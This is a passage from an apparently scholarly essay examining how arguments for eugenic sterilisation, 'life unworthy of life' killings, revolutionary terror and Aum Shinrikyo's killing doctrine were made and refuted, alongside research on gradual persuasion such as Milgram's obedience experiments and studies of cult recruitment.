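Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, published a calculation of this kind in 1917. Starting from an American estimate that 3 people in 1,000 were feeble-minded, he wrote that it would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years, to reduce the figure to 1 in 100,000. Opponents of eugenics eagerly quoted him. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) recounts how the statistician Ronald Fisher replied in 1924 by presenting the same mathematics differently. On Punnett's assumptions, the number of people with the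 condition would fall by 17.4% in one generation and by more than 40% in three. Fisher added that feeble-minded people tended to have children with each other, which would concentrate the defective copies of the gene and make sterilisation work faster.

Both men were right about the mathematics, but Fisher assumed for his figure that the condition affects 1 person in 100. If it affects 3 in 1,000, the same formula gives a fall of about 10% in the first generation.

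Britain's Eugenics Society, which was campaigning to legalise voluntary sterilisation, distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. Its president, Bernard Mallet, asked him for a longer pamphlet to impress doctors, which Fisher never wrote. Mallet wanted "something technical and rather difficult to understand" with a formula or two. He evidently believed in his cause, but he also saw that people struggle to rebut an argument they can't easily follow.

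The doctors answered with evidence instead of algebra. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist, observed that only about 5% of people whom doctors had certified as mentally deficient had a certified parent, so sterilising such people could prevent at most about 5% of cases. In Punnett's model, if 1 in 100 people had the condition, 19% of those with it would have an affected parent. Tredgold's figure may have been too low, since some parents with the condition would have escaped certification, but Fisher had no comparable evidence. The Society's leaders had called Fisher's figure one of their chief weapons in July 1930, but they dropped it from their pamphlet before the end of the year.

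### What the calculation leaves untouched

Punnett's calculation refutes the claim that sterilising people with a recessive condition would soon get rid of it, but it doesn't show that sterilising them is wrong. Someone who accepted Holmes's reasoning could say that a fall of 17%, or even 5%, justified the operation. And a condition caused by a dominant gene, which affects everyone with at least one defective copy, would nearly disappear in one generation if the state could sterilise everyone affected before they had children.

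Punnett was himself a eugenicist. According to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026), he concluded that the state would also have to identify carriers and restrict their childbearing. If 1 in 100 people had the condition, that would mean interfering with nearly a fifth of the population, almost all of them healthy. Punnett took this as a reason to extend eugenics, though some readers would see it as grounds for abandoning the idea.

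The calculation also depends on the false assumption that feeble-mindedness is a single recessive condition. This belief owed much to the family histories that the American psychologist Henry Goddard published from 1910, which researchers later found were partly embellished and fabricated. The data of the Eugenics Record Office, whose experts gave evidence against Carrie Buck, were also unreliable. Heron (1913), in *Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*, objected that the office biased its results by telling its field-workers to look for particular kinds of people. Heron worked at the Galton Laboratory in London and wanted eugenics to succeed, so nobody could dismiss him as an enemy of the movement. Whitehead did not challenge the office's evidence, although Heron had published his criticism eleven years earlier.

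It took longer to find out what caused mental disability than to show that the data were biased. Lionel Penrose, a British doctor, began work at an institution in Colchester in 1931 and published his survey of its patients in 1938. He concluded that their disabilities had many causes, some genetic and some environmental. Aylward and colleagues point out that he later argued, using statistical methods Fisher had invented, that a slightly better environment could outweigh any effect of selective breeding. This part of the case supports the suspicion that refuting takes longer than persuading, since Penrose had to examine patients and their relatives, while Goddard could draw a family tree from hearsay.

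### Chesterton's objection

G. K. Chesterton, an English journalist and novelist, objected to the idea of feeble-mindedness without relying on a survey. In *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922), most of which he had written before the First World War, he attacked the British law of 1913 that let officials confine people as feeble-minded. He complained that the law treated people as mad when no doctor would call them mad. He thought that everyone could recognise a lunatic, but that "feeble-minded" had no clear limits, so officials could apply it to almost any poor person whose way of life they disliked. He also doubted that anybody knew what to breed for. He credited the novelist H. G. Wells with the observation that health is a balance among many qualities, which parents cannot simply hand down like a single trait.

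Five years later, Carrie Buck's case confirmed Chesterton's fear about the word. Lombardo concludes that Priddy's real evidence of her deficiency was that she had a child while unmarried. Chesterton had found a weak premise with little effort, before Holmes wrote his opinion.

His objection does not answer every argument for eugenics. Huntington's disease is a fatal hereditary brain disease that doctors could recognise in 1922, and each child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting it. A eugenicist who wanted to sterilise only people with Huntington's could agree with everything Chesterton wrote about the feeble-minded. To answer that proposal, a critic has to explain why the state may not decide who has children even when it understands the heredity perfectly. Chesterton believed it may not, but he asserted this more than he argued for it. He spent many pages claiming that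 eugenics served rich employers who wanted to control the poor, but even if he was right about their motives, their argument could still be sound.

### From a right to die to a permission to kill

In 1920, Karl Binding, a retired professor of criminal law at Leipzig, and Alfred Hoche, a psychiatrist at Freiburg, published *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Life*, a tract of about sixty pages. Binding, who died shortly before publication, wrote the legal part, and Hoche added a medical commentary.

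Binding began with suicide. German law did not forbid it, and he reasoned that each person is sovereign over his own life. He next argued that a doctor who gives a painless death to a dying patient in agony only replaces one cause of death with a gentler one. He regarded this as a kind of treatment, which a doctor could give without consent if the patient was unconscious. He then asked whether some lives have permanently lost all value, both for the people living them and for society.

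In 1920, the German jurist Karl Binding argued that the lives of three groups of people had lost all value. The first was incurably ill or wounded people who understood their condition and asked to die. The second was people he called incurable idiots. The third was people whom an injury had left unconscious and who, he thought, would wake only to misery. He wrote that the second group had no will either to live or to die. In his view, they could not consent to their deaths, but killing them would not override any wish to live. He therefore proposed letting their relatives or guardians apply to a committee of two doctors and a lawyer, which would decide.

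The steps are small, but Binding drops the requirement of consent along the way. He started from a person's authority over his own life, which a patient uses when he asks to die. A person who cannot ask is not using that authority, but Binding treated the lack of an objection as if it were permission. The authority belongs to the person himself and does not pass to a committee when he cannot speak.

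The word "value" changes its meaning at the same point. When a dying patient begs for death, his life has lost its value to him, and he is the judge of that. Binding also asked whether a life had lost its value to society. He assumed that the lives of people who could not speak for themselves had no value to them, which left only their value to others. Hoche then measured that in money. He estimated that German institutions held 20,000 to 30,000 such people, at an average cost of 1,300 marks a year each, or 65,000 marks a person if each lived for fifty years. He called them "mentally dead" and a kind of ballast. He also argued that pity for them was misplaced because they did not suffer, although the argument had begun with patients whose suffering made death a mercy.

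Binding admitted that his committee might make mistakes, but replied that humanity loses so many members through error that one more or less hardly matters. That answer makes sense only if we count the loss to humanity and ignore the loss to the person killed by mistake. Like Holmes, who had fought in the American Civil War, Binding appealed to the sacrifices of soldiers, contrasting the young men lying dead on the battlefields with the care that asylums gave their inmates.

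A reader can see these shifts without special knowledge, but a critic cannot simply reject the whole tract. Many people now accept that a dying patient may ask for death, and courts in several countries let doctors stop treating patients who will never regain consciousness. A critic who agrees has to say exactly where Binding went wrong, while a reader who agreed with the early pages may not notice that the later ones need a different justification.

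### What the parents answered

Ewald Meltzer, who ran the Katharinenhof, an asylum for disabled children in Saxony, published a reply to Binding and Hoche in 1925. He denied that his patients had no will to live. He lived among them and saw that many enjoyed their lives. He also thought caring for them was good for the people who did it.

In 1920 Meltzer also sent a questionnaire to the parents or guardians of 200 of his patients, asking whether they would agree in any case to a painless shortening of the child's life once experts had established that the child was incurably "idiotic". He expected most of them to refuse. Of the 162 who replied, 119 (73%) said yes and 43 said no. Only 19 of those 43 also refused under every narrower condition he offered, such as the parent's own death or severe suffering by the child. Some parents added that they did not want to make the decision and would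 prefer the doctors to act and tell them that the child had died of an illness.

The result does not depend on the 38 people who did not reply, because 119 is a majority of all 200. But all these families had placed a child in an institution, so they were not typical of parents of disabled children. The question also told them to take the experts' verdict as certain. Meltzer thought they wanted both to be free of a burden and to have a clear conscience. Nobody asked the people whose lives were in question, as was also the case at Valladolid.

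The survey counts against the hope that people who know the facts will reject a misleading argument when it concerns someone close to them. Meltzer had the better evidence about what his patients' lives were like, but most of their parents still disagreed with him. The survey cannot show whether killing the children would have been right.

The other side later used the figures he had honestly published. In 1939 Theodor Morell, Hitler's doctor, drew on the survey in notes on a programme for killing disabled people, inferring that many parents would rather not know. Hitler authorised the programme that autumn. By August 1941 its staff had gassed about 70,000 patients in six killing centres and sent the families letters with invented causes of death. Medical assessors chose the victims from forms, usually without seeing them, and gave great weight to whether a patient could work.

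Historians disagree about how much the tract contributed to the Nazi programme of killing disabled people. Binding insisted that nobody should kill a person who wanted to live, and he would have let a mother keep her child alive if she took on its care. The programme's organisers ignored both conditions and had other motives, including eugenics and the wish to free hospital beds for the war. But the tract had made the idea respectable among educated people, and defendants at the postwar trials appealed to the tract.

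Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, gave a much shorter reply than Meltzer's in a sermon on 3 August 1941. He said that if people may kill others for being unproductive, then everyone will be in danger when they grow old, and so will soldiers who come home disabled. Like Lincoln's note on slavery, this applied the argument to the people it was supposed to persuade. It also attacked the idea that a life is worth only what it contributes to others. Opponents of the killings secretly copied the sermon and passed it around the country. Hitler halted the gassing three weeks later, but historians dispute how much the sermon influenced his decision, since the programme had already reached its planned number of victims. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until the end of the war.

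## The defence of political terror

Ewald Meltzer could answer Binding by describing patients who enjoyed their lives. A critic has no comparable evidence when someone defends a killing by claiming it will do good decades later. Supporters of the Russian Revolution wrote some of the most skilful defences of this kind.

### Trotsky's answer to Kautsky

The Bolsheviks, the Marxist party that took power in Russia in November 1917, were soon fighting a civil war. In September 1918, after an attempt on Lenin's life, they announced a Red Terror. Their political police, the Cheka, took hostages and shot many thousands of people without a public trial. Karl Kautsky, the best-known Marxist theorist in Germany, condemned this in *Terrorism and Communism* (1919). Leon Trotsky, who commanded the Red Army, replied in 1920 with a book of the same title. Claudin says in *Democracy and Dictatorship in Lenin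 and Kautsky* that Trotsky wrote it on the armoured train that took him to the front.

In *Terrorism and Communism*, Trotsky treated the choice between imprisoning opponents and shooting them as a question of expediency, not principle. He argued that a class that has just lost power expects to win it back, so the threat of prison doesn't frighten it but shooting does, because a revolution "kills individuals, and intimidates thousands". He also pointed out that Kautsky excused the terror of the French Revolution and supported the Paris Commune of 1871, which had also taken hostages.

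Critics asked how the Cheka differed from the Tsar's police. Trotsky replied that the Tsar's police had attacked workers who were fighting for socialism, while the Cheka shot landlords, capitalists and generals who wanted to restore capitalism. He supported this distinction by claiming that the workers were a rising class and the capitalists a doomed one, so terror could only delay the workers' victory but would hasten the capitalists' end.

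But only the outcome can show which class was rising. Trotsky could take the terror's success as proof that it was the workers, and blame any failure on foreign armies or bad luck.

Kautsky had made a testable prediction that without a free press, nothing would restrain the "bandits and adventurers" who gather around unlimited power. Trotsky answered that the Soviet government had dealt with such people better than any other government ever had. In 1938, exiled by Stalin, he wrote in *Their Morals and Ours* that Stalin's political police surpassed all other regimes in the nakedness of their crimes. He didn't concede that Kautsky had been right, but blamed Russia's backwardness and isolation, which may well have mattered. But by closing the opposition's newspapers, the Bolsheviks had also made it harder for anyone in Russia to find out what the terror was achieving.

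### Means, ends and a law of history

*Their Morals and Ours* (1938) gives the argument in general form. Between 1936 and 1938, veteran Bolsheviks confessed to treason at three public trials in Moscow, and Stalin's government shot most of them. Many critics said Stalin was only doing what Lenin and Trotsky had done.

Trotsky's reply began from the premise that only an end can justify a means. He argued that the end also needs justifying, and that it is justified if it increases human power over nature and abolishes the power of people over one another. People may therefore do whatever really leads to the liberation of mankind, and the laws of social development, above all the law of class struggle, show what leads there. He concluded that revolutionaries may use whatever violence the class struggle requires.

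Trotsky did set limits. In a passage that Workers Vanguard's *On Revolutionary Morality* (2006) reprints with approval, he rejected methods that set workers against each other, try to make the masses happy without their participation, or teach them to worship leaders. Stalin violated these limits. The Red Army also seems to have violated them in 1921, when it attacked the sailors of Kronstadt, who had demanded free elections to the soviets, or workers' councils. But Trotsky argued in 1938 that most of the revolutionary sailors of 1917 had left by then, and that their replacements represented the backward part of the peasantry. Such limits give workers little protection if those using force also decide who counts as a worker.

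In 1919, Trotsky issued a decree that let the Red Army hold the relatives of disloyal commanders as hostages. A paper run by German exiles called this barbarism, just like Stalin's arrests of innocent relatives. Trotsky accepted full responsibility for the decree and said that only the historical content of the struggle could justify it. He wrote that a slave-owner who uses cunning and violence to chain a slave is not the moral equal of a slave who uses them to break the chains. This is true, but the comparison doesn't cover an officer's wife or child, who is neither the slave nor the slave-owner.

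A year later, Trotsky (1939), in *Moralists and Sycophants Against Marxism*, added that hostages at least have ties to one side, while a shell may kill anybody, so people who accept any modern war already accept the deaths of innocents. He mocked his critics by drafting a moral code for civil war that begins by forbidding hostages and ends by forbidding rifles and bayonets. In civil wars, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 prohibited taking hostages and executing people without a proper trial, but they did not prohibit rifles. Although armies often break these rules, the rules show that someone can accept a war and consistently reject some ways of fighting it.

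### Dewey's reply

The American philosopher John Dewey had no wish to discredit Trotsky. In 1937 he had chaired a commission that investigated the Moscow charges against Trotsky and found him not guilty. Dewey's *On Their Morals and Ours* (1938), first published as *Means and Ends*, accepts that only consequences can justify a means and that the goal is the liberation of mankind.

Dewey then distinguished two meanings of "end", the consequences that an action produces and the aim that a person has in mind. Only the consequences can justify the action. A man may sincerely believe that shooting hostages will help to free mankind, but his belief is not evidence that it will. Anyone who took the first premise seriously would compare the likely consequences of all the available means. Trotsky had instead deduced the means from a law of history. Dewey compared this to a doctor who deduces the only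 road to health from a law of biology, and so sees no need to examine anything further.

The deduction fails even if it is a law that classes always struggle, because the law does not imply that their struggle will end in liberation. It also does not show which method of struggle to choose, and strikes, elections and mass shootings are likely to have very different results.

Trotsky often dismissed his critics by claiming that they relied on eternal moral truths, and he called the idea of an inborn moral sense a "cowardly philosophical pseudonym for God". This dismissal did not apply to Dewey, who rejected eternal truths as firmly as Trotsky did. Because Dewey granted so much of Trotsky's position in his reply, readers could also see exactly which step of the argument failed, and that it failed by Trotsky's own standard.

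New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* describes Trotsky's essay as a forty-page pamphlet. Dewey answered it in a few pages, within six months, which counts against the suspicion that refuting takes longer than persuading. But he refuted only the argument. He did not examine the terror's results, and he allowed that evidence might show some form of class struggle to be a good means. Proving that the terror had done more harm than good would still have required studying the history.

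### Why Trotsky's followers were not persuaded

Trotsky intended to answer Dewey, but one of Stalin's agents killed him in August 1940 before he could. George Novack, who had been secretary of the American committee that helped to set up Dewey's commission, answered for him in *Liberal Morality* (Novack, 1965). He wrote that Marxists had drawn the laws of class struggle from centuries of evidence rather than inventing them. By his account, a union knows in advance that an employer will resist a wage claim, just as a lathe operator knows that a wooden peg won't cut steel.

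Novack was right that people need not treat every wage dispute as if it were the first. But the lathe operator's rule comes from cuts that people have watched from start to finish. Nobody had watched a class struggle end in the liberation of mankind. Novack's evidence therefore showed at most that classes struggle, and Dewey had already explained why that was not enough.

Novack also attributed Dewey's mistake to his class, saying that his preference for compromise came from his "interests and outlook as a middle class intellectual". Trotsky had said something similar about his own critics, granting that they sympathised with the oppressed but saying that "objectively" they remained captives of the ruling class's morality. Victor Serge, a former Bolshevik who had translated Trotsky's essay into French, criticised it in a 1940 manuscript, first published in 2015 as *Unpublished Manuscript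 on Their Morals and Ours*. Its translator notes that Serge found the germs of Stalinism in early Bolshevism. Downing (2015), in *Victor Serge's 1940 polemic against Trotsky's Their Morals and Ours (1938)*, promptly dismissed Serge's criticism as petty-bourgeois liberalism.

Every critic belongs to some class, so this answer is always available and takes only a sentence. A critic who defends his character stops pressing his objection, but if he ignores the charge, he seems to admit it. A person's interests can be a good reason to check what he says, as with the officials who defended the 1840 census, but they don't show that he is wrong. Trotsky had an interest in the question too, since he had issued the hostage decree.

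Socialists outside Trotsky's movement were easier to convince. The anarchist Wayne Price, for example, agrees that means and ends depend on each other. In *Our Morals and Theirs*, he writes that the liberation of humanity means a free and democratic society, but that the Bolsheviks' methods produced a party dictatorship over the working people.

### Merleau-Ponty on the Moscow trials

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty made a more cautious case in *Humanism and Terror* (1947). His main example was Nikolai Bukharin, a Bolshevik leader whom a Moscow court condemned to death in March 1938. Bukharin accepted a general responsibility for the opposition's crimes but denied being a spy, and Merleau-Ponty believed his denial. But he thought that a revolutionary court judges people by the future it is trying to create, not by laws inherited from the past. Bukharin had opposed Stalin's forced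 collectivisation of farms. With war approaching, such opposition could have divided the country and helped Germany, whatever he intended, and after the Soviet victory in 1945 it could look like treason.

Merleau-Ponty compared Bukharin with the French who collaborated with Germany after 1940. Some of them honestly believed that Germany had won for good. The Allied victory made them traitors, and it made heroes of people who had resisted with almost no hope. Merleau-Ponty thought that anyone who held collaborators responsible for an outcome they had not foreseen could hardly object in principle to judging Bukharin the same way.

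The comparison is weaker than it looks, because French courts could charge many collaborators with things they had done, such as denouncing their neighbours to the German police. But the case against Bukharin depended on a guess about what would have happened if he had got his way. A court could convict Stalin on the same kind of guess, since his purges killed three of the Red Army's five marshals and thousands of other officers shortly before Germany invaded.

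Postponing the verdict also makes ordinary evidence useless. Dewey's commission had discredited particular stories, such as one defendant's account of a meeting in 1932 at a Copenhagen hotel that had closed in 1917. Evidence of that kind cannot discredit a charge that a man's open political opposition might have helped an enemy in a later war.

Merleau-Ponty didn't assume that the verdict would be favourable. He thought revolutionary violence was defensible only if it led to more humane relations between people, and he saw signs that it was not doing so in the Soviet Union. He concluded that one could be neither a Communist nor an anti-Communist, and decided to wait.

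### Camus's answer

In *The Rebel* (1951), the French writer Albert Camus replied that courts convict people without waiting for the end of history. If only the end of history can show who was guilty, then nobody knows yet, and whoever holds power will announce the verdict in the meantime. In practice, therefore, people who appeal to the verdict of the future are accepting whatever the present government decides.

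Camus also asked what justifies the end if the end justifies the means. Trotsky had looked for the answer in a more distant end. Camus thought it lay in the means, because people who pursue freedom by mass killing give others good reason to doubt that they will bring it.

A listener can grasp these points without studying the Soviet Union or waiting for the future. But they will not persuade someone who thinks the party can calculate the future as astronomers calculate an eclipse. To answer that person, a critic has to address the law of history that Dewey attacked. They also did not persuade Jean-Paul Sartre, editor of the journal *Les Temps modernes*. In a public reply to Camus in 1952, Sartre said that Camus, who had grown up in poverty in Algiers, might once have been poor but was now a bourgeois.

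Merleau-Ponty had already begun to change his mind for other reasons. In January 1950, he and Sartre wrote that a country is not socialist when one in twenty of its citizens is in a camp. The Korean War, which began that June when the Communist North invaded the South, convinced him that his waiting had been a way of taking sides. In *Adventures of the Dialectic* (1955), he gave up his earlier position and wrote that revolutions are true as movements but false as regimes. Events seem to have persuaded him more than arguments did, but they could because he had said in advance what would count against his view.

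Trotsky's followers show how differently people can treat a failed prediction. In 1939, Trotsky wrote that all the parties of capitalist society would perish in the coming catastrophe and only the party of world socialist revolution would survive. In 1965, conservatives, liberals and social democrats governed most of Western Europe, and Trotsky's party was tiny. His follower Novack still wrote that workers would be obliged to abolish private ownership of industry "in the long run". A defender who never gives a date can respond to contrary evidence by saying that the prediction needs more time.

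### Schmitt and the killings of 1934

Between 30 June and 2 July 1934, Hitler had the SS and the police kill at least 85 people without trial, including Ernst Röhm, the head of the Nazi stormtroopers, and the former chancellor Kurt von Schleicher. On 3 July the cabinet passed a law that declared the killings lawful as an emergency defence of the state. That claim could be checked, because it implied that someone had been about to attack the state. Historians have found no good evidence that Röhm was planning a coup.

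Carl Schmitt, one of Germany's leading constitutional lawyers, offered a different defence on 1 August in an article called *The Führer Protects the Law*. He argued that a true leader is always a judge as well, because the authority to judge comes from the authority to lead. He concluded that Hitler's action was not subject to the courts, because it was itself the highest justice. Schmitt added that the state should prosecute anyone who had killed without authority during those three days, but that the leader himself determined what his action covered.

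People normally use the law as a standard for judging what a ruler does. Schmitt kept the word "law" but made the ruler's own act the standard. He could therefore accept proof that the victims had faced no charge and had no chance to defend themselves, and still call the killings lawful. To refute him, a critic would first have to show that a leader's command is not enough to make a killing lawful, which takes a long argument in legal philosophy.

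A quicker way to expose the change is to ask what the leader could order that would be unlawful. If the answer is nothing, then "the killings were lawful" means only that Hitler ordered them, which he had told parliament himself. Schmitt anticipated objections, writing that anyone who set judges against the leader was trying to overthrow the state with the help of the courts. Few lawyers in Germany could safely reply to that in print. In 1957 a Munich court returned to the older standard and sentenced two former SS officers to eighteen months in prison for their part in the killings.

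These devices burden a critic in different ways. If his opponents defer the verdict, he must wait or argue about whether anyone can know the future. If they explain his objection by his class, he must choose between defending himself and repeating what they have refused to hear. If they change the standard, he may win every dispute about the facts and still prove nothing. The flaw is still not hard to find, and a listener who has not taken sides can follow the answers in a few minutes. Refutation is harder when the listener already accepts the device, because he then has a reason to disregard each new objection before considering it.

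### The victims of refusing violence

The defenders' best argument is that violence can be justified when it prevents something worse, which does not depend on a law of history. Trotsky asked whether one may kill a murderer who raises a knife over a child, and whether slaves may rise against their masters. Anyone who says yes has given up the principle that human life is always sacred. In *Their Morals and Ours*, he added that supporters of the Spanish Republic accepted a war that would kill old people and children because they thought a fascist victory would be worse. Merleau-Ponty likewise held that people can only choose between kinds of violence, and that those who refuse to use force against the violent become their accomplices. This was hard to deny in 1947, two years after Allied armies had stopped Hitler. American slavery had also survived the arguments against it and ended in a war.

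Camus accepted much of this. He had edited a French Resistance newspaper, and he admired Ivan Kaliayev, a Russian revolutionary who set out in 1905 to kill Grand Duke Sergei. Kaliayev held back his bomb when he saw two children in the carriage. He killed the Grand Duke two days later and refused to ask for a pardon. Camus thought such a killing could be necessary but could never be excused.

The example of the child justifies some violence, but a policy of terror needs much more justification. There, the person who dies is the attacker, the danger is obvious, and everyone soon knows whether the child is safe. A hostage has attacked nobody, and many things must go right after his death before mankind is liberated. Small doubts add up here as they do in a long argument. If ten independent steps are each 90% likely to succeed, all ten will succeed only about 35% of the time, and the hostage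 dies whether or not they do. People who refuse to fight also rely on predictions, so this uncertainty does not prove that they are right.

Trotsky thought the American Civil War supported his argument. Lincoln's government had jailed suspected Southern sympathisers without trial and suppressed newspapers, and most people in the North had approved. But Lincoln stood for re-election in November 1864, during the war, against a party that wanted a ceasefire, even though he had written in August that he would probably lose. Voters who thought his harsh measures were failing could have removed him, but by 1920 Russians could not vote the Bolsheviks out.

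## Persuasion by small steps in cults and extremist groups

Unlike Trotsky, who defended hostage-taking openly, cults and extremist groups rarely begin with their most extreme demand. They may invite a newcomer to dinner, then to a weekend of lectures, and only much later ask him to give up his job. Someone who would have refused that last request at the start may agree to it after the earlier steps.

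One explanation is that people compare each request with the previous one rather than with where they started. Suppose a man refuses any request that seems more than 20 units worse than what he compares it with, and the requests get worse in steps of 15 units, starting from doing nothing. If he compares each request with what he has just done, he never refuses, and the thirtieth is 450 units worse than doing nothing. He would refuse the second request, at 30 units, if he compared it with doing nothing.

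Refusing also becomes awkward, because a man who stops at the twentieth step has to explain to himself why he accepted the nineteenth, which was almost the same. Each step relies on the premise that if the previous step was permissible, so is the next, because the difference is too small to matter. That premise seems true every time, as it does in the philosophers' chain of pains, where each pain is slightly milder and longer than the one before. An outsider can object in a sentence by comparing the latest step with the first. This shows the man that the reasoning is flawed, but not which step he should have refused.

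### Milgram's shock generator

The American psychologist Stanley Milgram, in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), told forty men from around New Haven, Connecticut, that they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. Each participant had to give a man in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, going up one switch each time. The machine had 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in 15-volt steps. The shocks were fake, and the other man was Milgram's accomplice. He pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts, then went silent. Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on.

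Twenty-six of the forty men continued to 450 volts. Milgram had described the procedure to fourteen psychology students, and the most pessimistic predicted that 3 people in 100 would go that far.

Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and nine of the fourteen men who refused to finish stopped right after one of the two bouts of pounding. In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer compared several of Milgram's experiments and found that when the victim protested aloud, people were most likely to stop at 150 volts, where the victim first asked to be let out. This fits the small-steps explanation, because people tended to stop where a step differed from the last one in more than voltage.

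But Milgram did not vary the size of the steps or ask anyone to start at 450 volts, and he left the small steps out of his own list of thirteen features that might help explain the results. A later variation came closer to testing their effect. The experimenter left the room, and an accomplice posing as another participant proposed going up one switch at a time. Four of twenty people continued to 450 volts. Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, psychologists who study terrorism, see this as the effect of gradual steps without an authority, though the accomplice was still pressing people to continue.

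The social psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants identified with the science and believed they were contributing to something worthwhile, and were not only obeying. The experimenter had four set phrases for people who hesitated, and the last was a plain order: "You have no other choice, you must go on." When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2009, everyone who heard that order refused. If obedience were the whole explanation, the order should have worked best. On Haslam and Reicher's account, participants went on because they accepted the argument that the research was worth the pain, and the even increases in shock gave them no obvious moment to reconsider it.

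Milgram reported that nearly all his participants believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues later examined his records and found that many participants had doubts, and that those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. So the figure of 26 in 40 probably overstates how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger in this way.

### A small request before a large one

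In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser of Stanford University published two experiments on whether a small favour makes people more likely to grant a large one. They telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. Of the women who received only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier. In the second experiment, 17% of householders agreed to have a large, ugly road-safety sign in the front garden, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique.

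According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, nobody has since found an effect as large. When researchers repeated the original experiment in 2003, the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) pooled studies that used requests to help other people or good causes, and estimated the effect at 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.59). An effect of that size would raise the share of people agreeing to the ugly sign from 17% to about 31%.

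That is still a useful gain for a charity, but it concerns good deeds. Ferguson and colleagues also pooled 132 results, from 14,443 people, on what people do after behaving badly or remembering that they did. They found no reliable tendency for one bad act to lead to another. People were more likely to make up for the first act by doing something good. These findings are a problem for explanations of atrocities that rely on small steps, but the experiments generally measure a single later act, with no group urging people on, so they cannot rule out that a long series of bad acts under group pressure works differently.

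It is also unclear why the technique works. The usual explanation is that people infer what they are like from what they do, so someone who has helped once starts to think of herself as helpful. If so, a bigger first favour should have a bigger effect. *Sequential‐Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), an earlier review of the experiments, did not find this.

### Who stayed in the Unification Church

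The Unification Church is a religious movement that Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954, and its members regard him as the Messiah. By the mid-1970s, many parents in Europe and North America believed it had brainwashed their adult children, and some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap them and hold them until they gave up their faith. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the brainwashing claim by following more than a thousand people who agreed to attend a residential workshop near London in 1979, as she recounts in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011).

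Most people who attended a workshop did not join the church. According to a review of Barker's book in The Spectator (1984), 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* reproduces, at second hand, figures of 8% and under 4% from a later book of hers. Most people who visited one of the church's centres never attended a workshop, and at least 999 in 1,000 of those who visited in 1979 were not members by the mid-1980s. Barker found more recently that most of the first generation born to members had also left.

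The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar pattern among 104 people in the United States, in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980). After the first two days, 71% left. Those who stayed felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. The 9% who eventually joined had much the same beliefs as people who had dropped out late, but weaker ties to people outside the group. The church's teaching seems to have influenced who stayed for the second stage, but personal ties had more to do with who joined.

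Despite these numbers, the church's methods may still have had an effect. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies*, the anthropologist Galanti (1984) describes attending a three-day workshop in northern California under an assumed identity. She expected brainwashing and did not find it, but was struck by how strongly the members influenced her by subtle means. Members rarely left guests alone and complimented them constantly. Barker was told in Liverpool that she had a beautiful nose. Recruiters around San Francisco often hid which group they belonged to, so guests had taken several steps toward joining before they learned which group it was.

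Barker's critics replied that 4% is a remarkable success rate for a short workshop, considering how much the converts gave up. But the method took far more work than writing a persuasive one-page argument. Members had to house, feed and lecture about twenty-five people to gain one who stayed for two years. When many people in Britain believed that the church had tens of thousands of followers there, Barker counted fewer than 150.

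### Aum Shinrikyo and killing for the victim's good

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious group that Shoko Asahara started as a yoga class in 1984. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist, interviewed former members for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999). He describes how Asahara came to teach that killing people could benefit the victims.

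Asahara's word for this was *poa*. It comes from a Tibetan Buddhist practice in which a teacher helps a dying person's consciousness reach a better rebirth, without hastening the death. In January 1987, before any member of the group had killed anyone, Asahara told a seminar that when a guru orders a disciple to kill someone, the victim's time has come, and this is the best moment for him to die.

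In 1988 a follower died while others were subjecting him to cold water, and the leaders secretly burned the body. Early the next year, they ordered the killing of a member who knew about the death and wanted to leave. That September, Asahara asked an audience to imagine a man who has lived well but is about to commit sins that will send him to hell. If someone who foresaw this killed him first, Asahara said, ordinary people would call it murder, but it would really be a fine *poa*. About six weeks later, his followers murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son.

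The group ran 25 candidates in the 1990 parliamentary election, and all of them lost. Asahara's preaching became more apocalyptic, and he described the outside world as so corrupt that everyone in it was accumulating bad karma. By his reasoning, death would benefit almost anyone, including strangers on a train.

The largest change in the doctrine is from accompanying a death to causing one. Asahara kept the word *poa* but changed what it referred to, as Binding had done with "value" when he moved from dying patients to people who could not speak. A listener could notice the change without knowing anything about Tibet. Asahara's claim that the victims gained was harder to dispute, because the gain lay in the next life and only he said he could see it.

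Ian Reader, a British scholar of Japanese religion, emphasizes the group's actions more than its teachings. In *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000), he traces the murders to beatings and other harsh treatment that leaders had already inflicted on followers for their spiritual good. On this view, the doctrine grew partly because the leaders had deaths to explain. The idea appeared at the 1987 seminar, before the first death, but Asahara gave the more explicit sermon after that death.

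It is hard to know how many people the doctrine convinced. Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan, and most knew nothing of the killings. Those who did know also had reason to be afraid to object.

### Whether belief comes before action

In *Friction* (2011), McCauley and Moskalenko list twelve ways people and groups become radical. A slippery slope of increasingly serious acts is only one of them. Others include anger over a personal injury, love for someone already in the group, and the wish for excitement or status. One of their cases is Adrian Michailov, a Russian student radical who ended up driving the getaway carriage when a comrade stabbed the head of the Tsar's political police in 1878.

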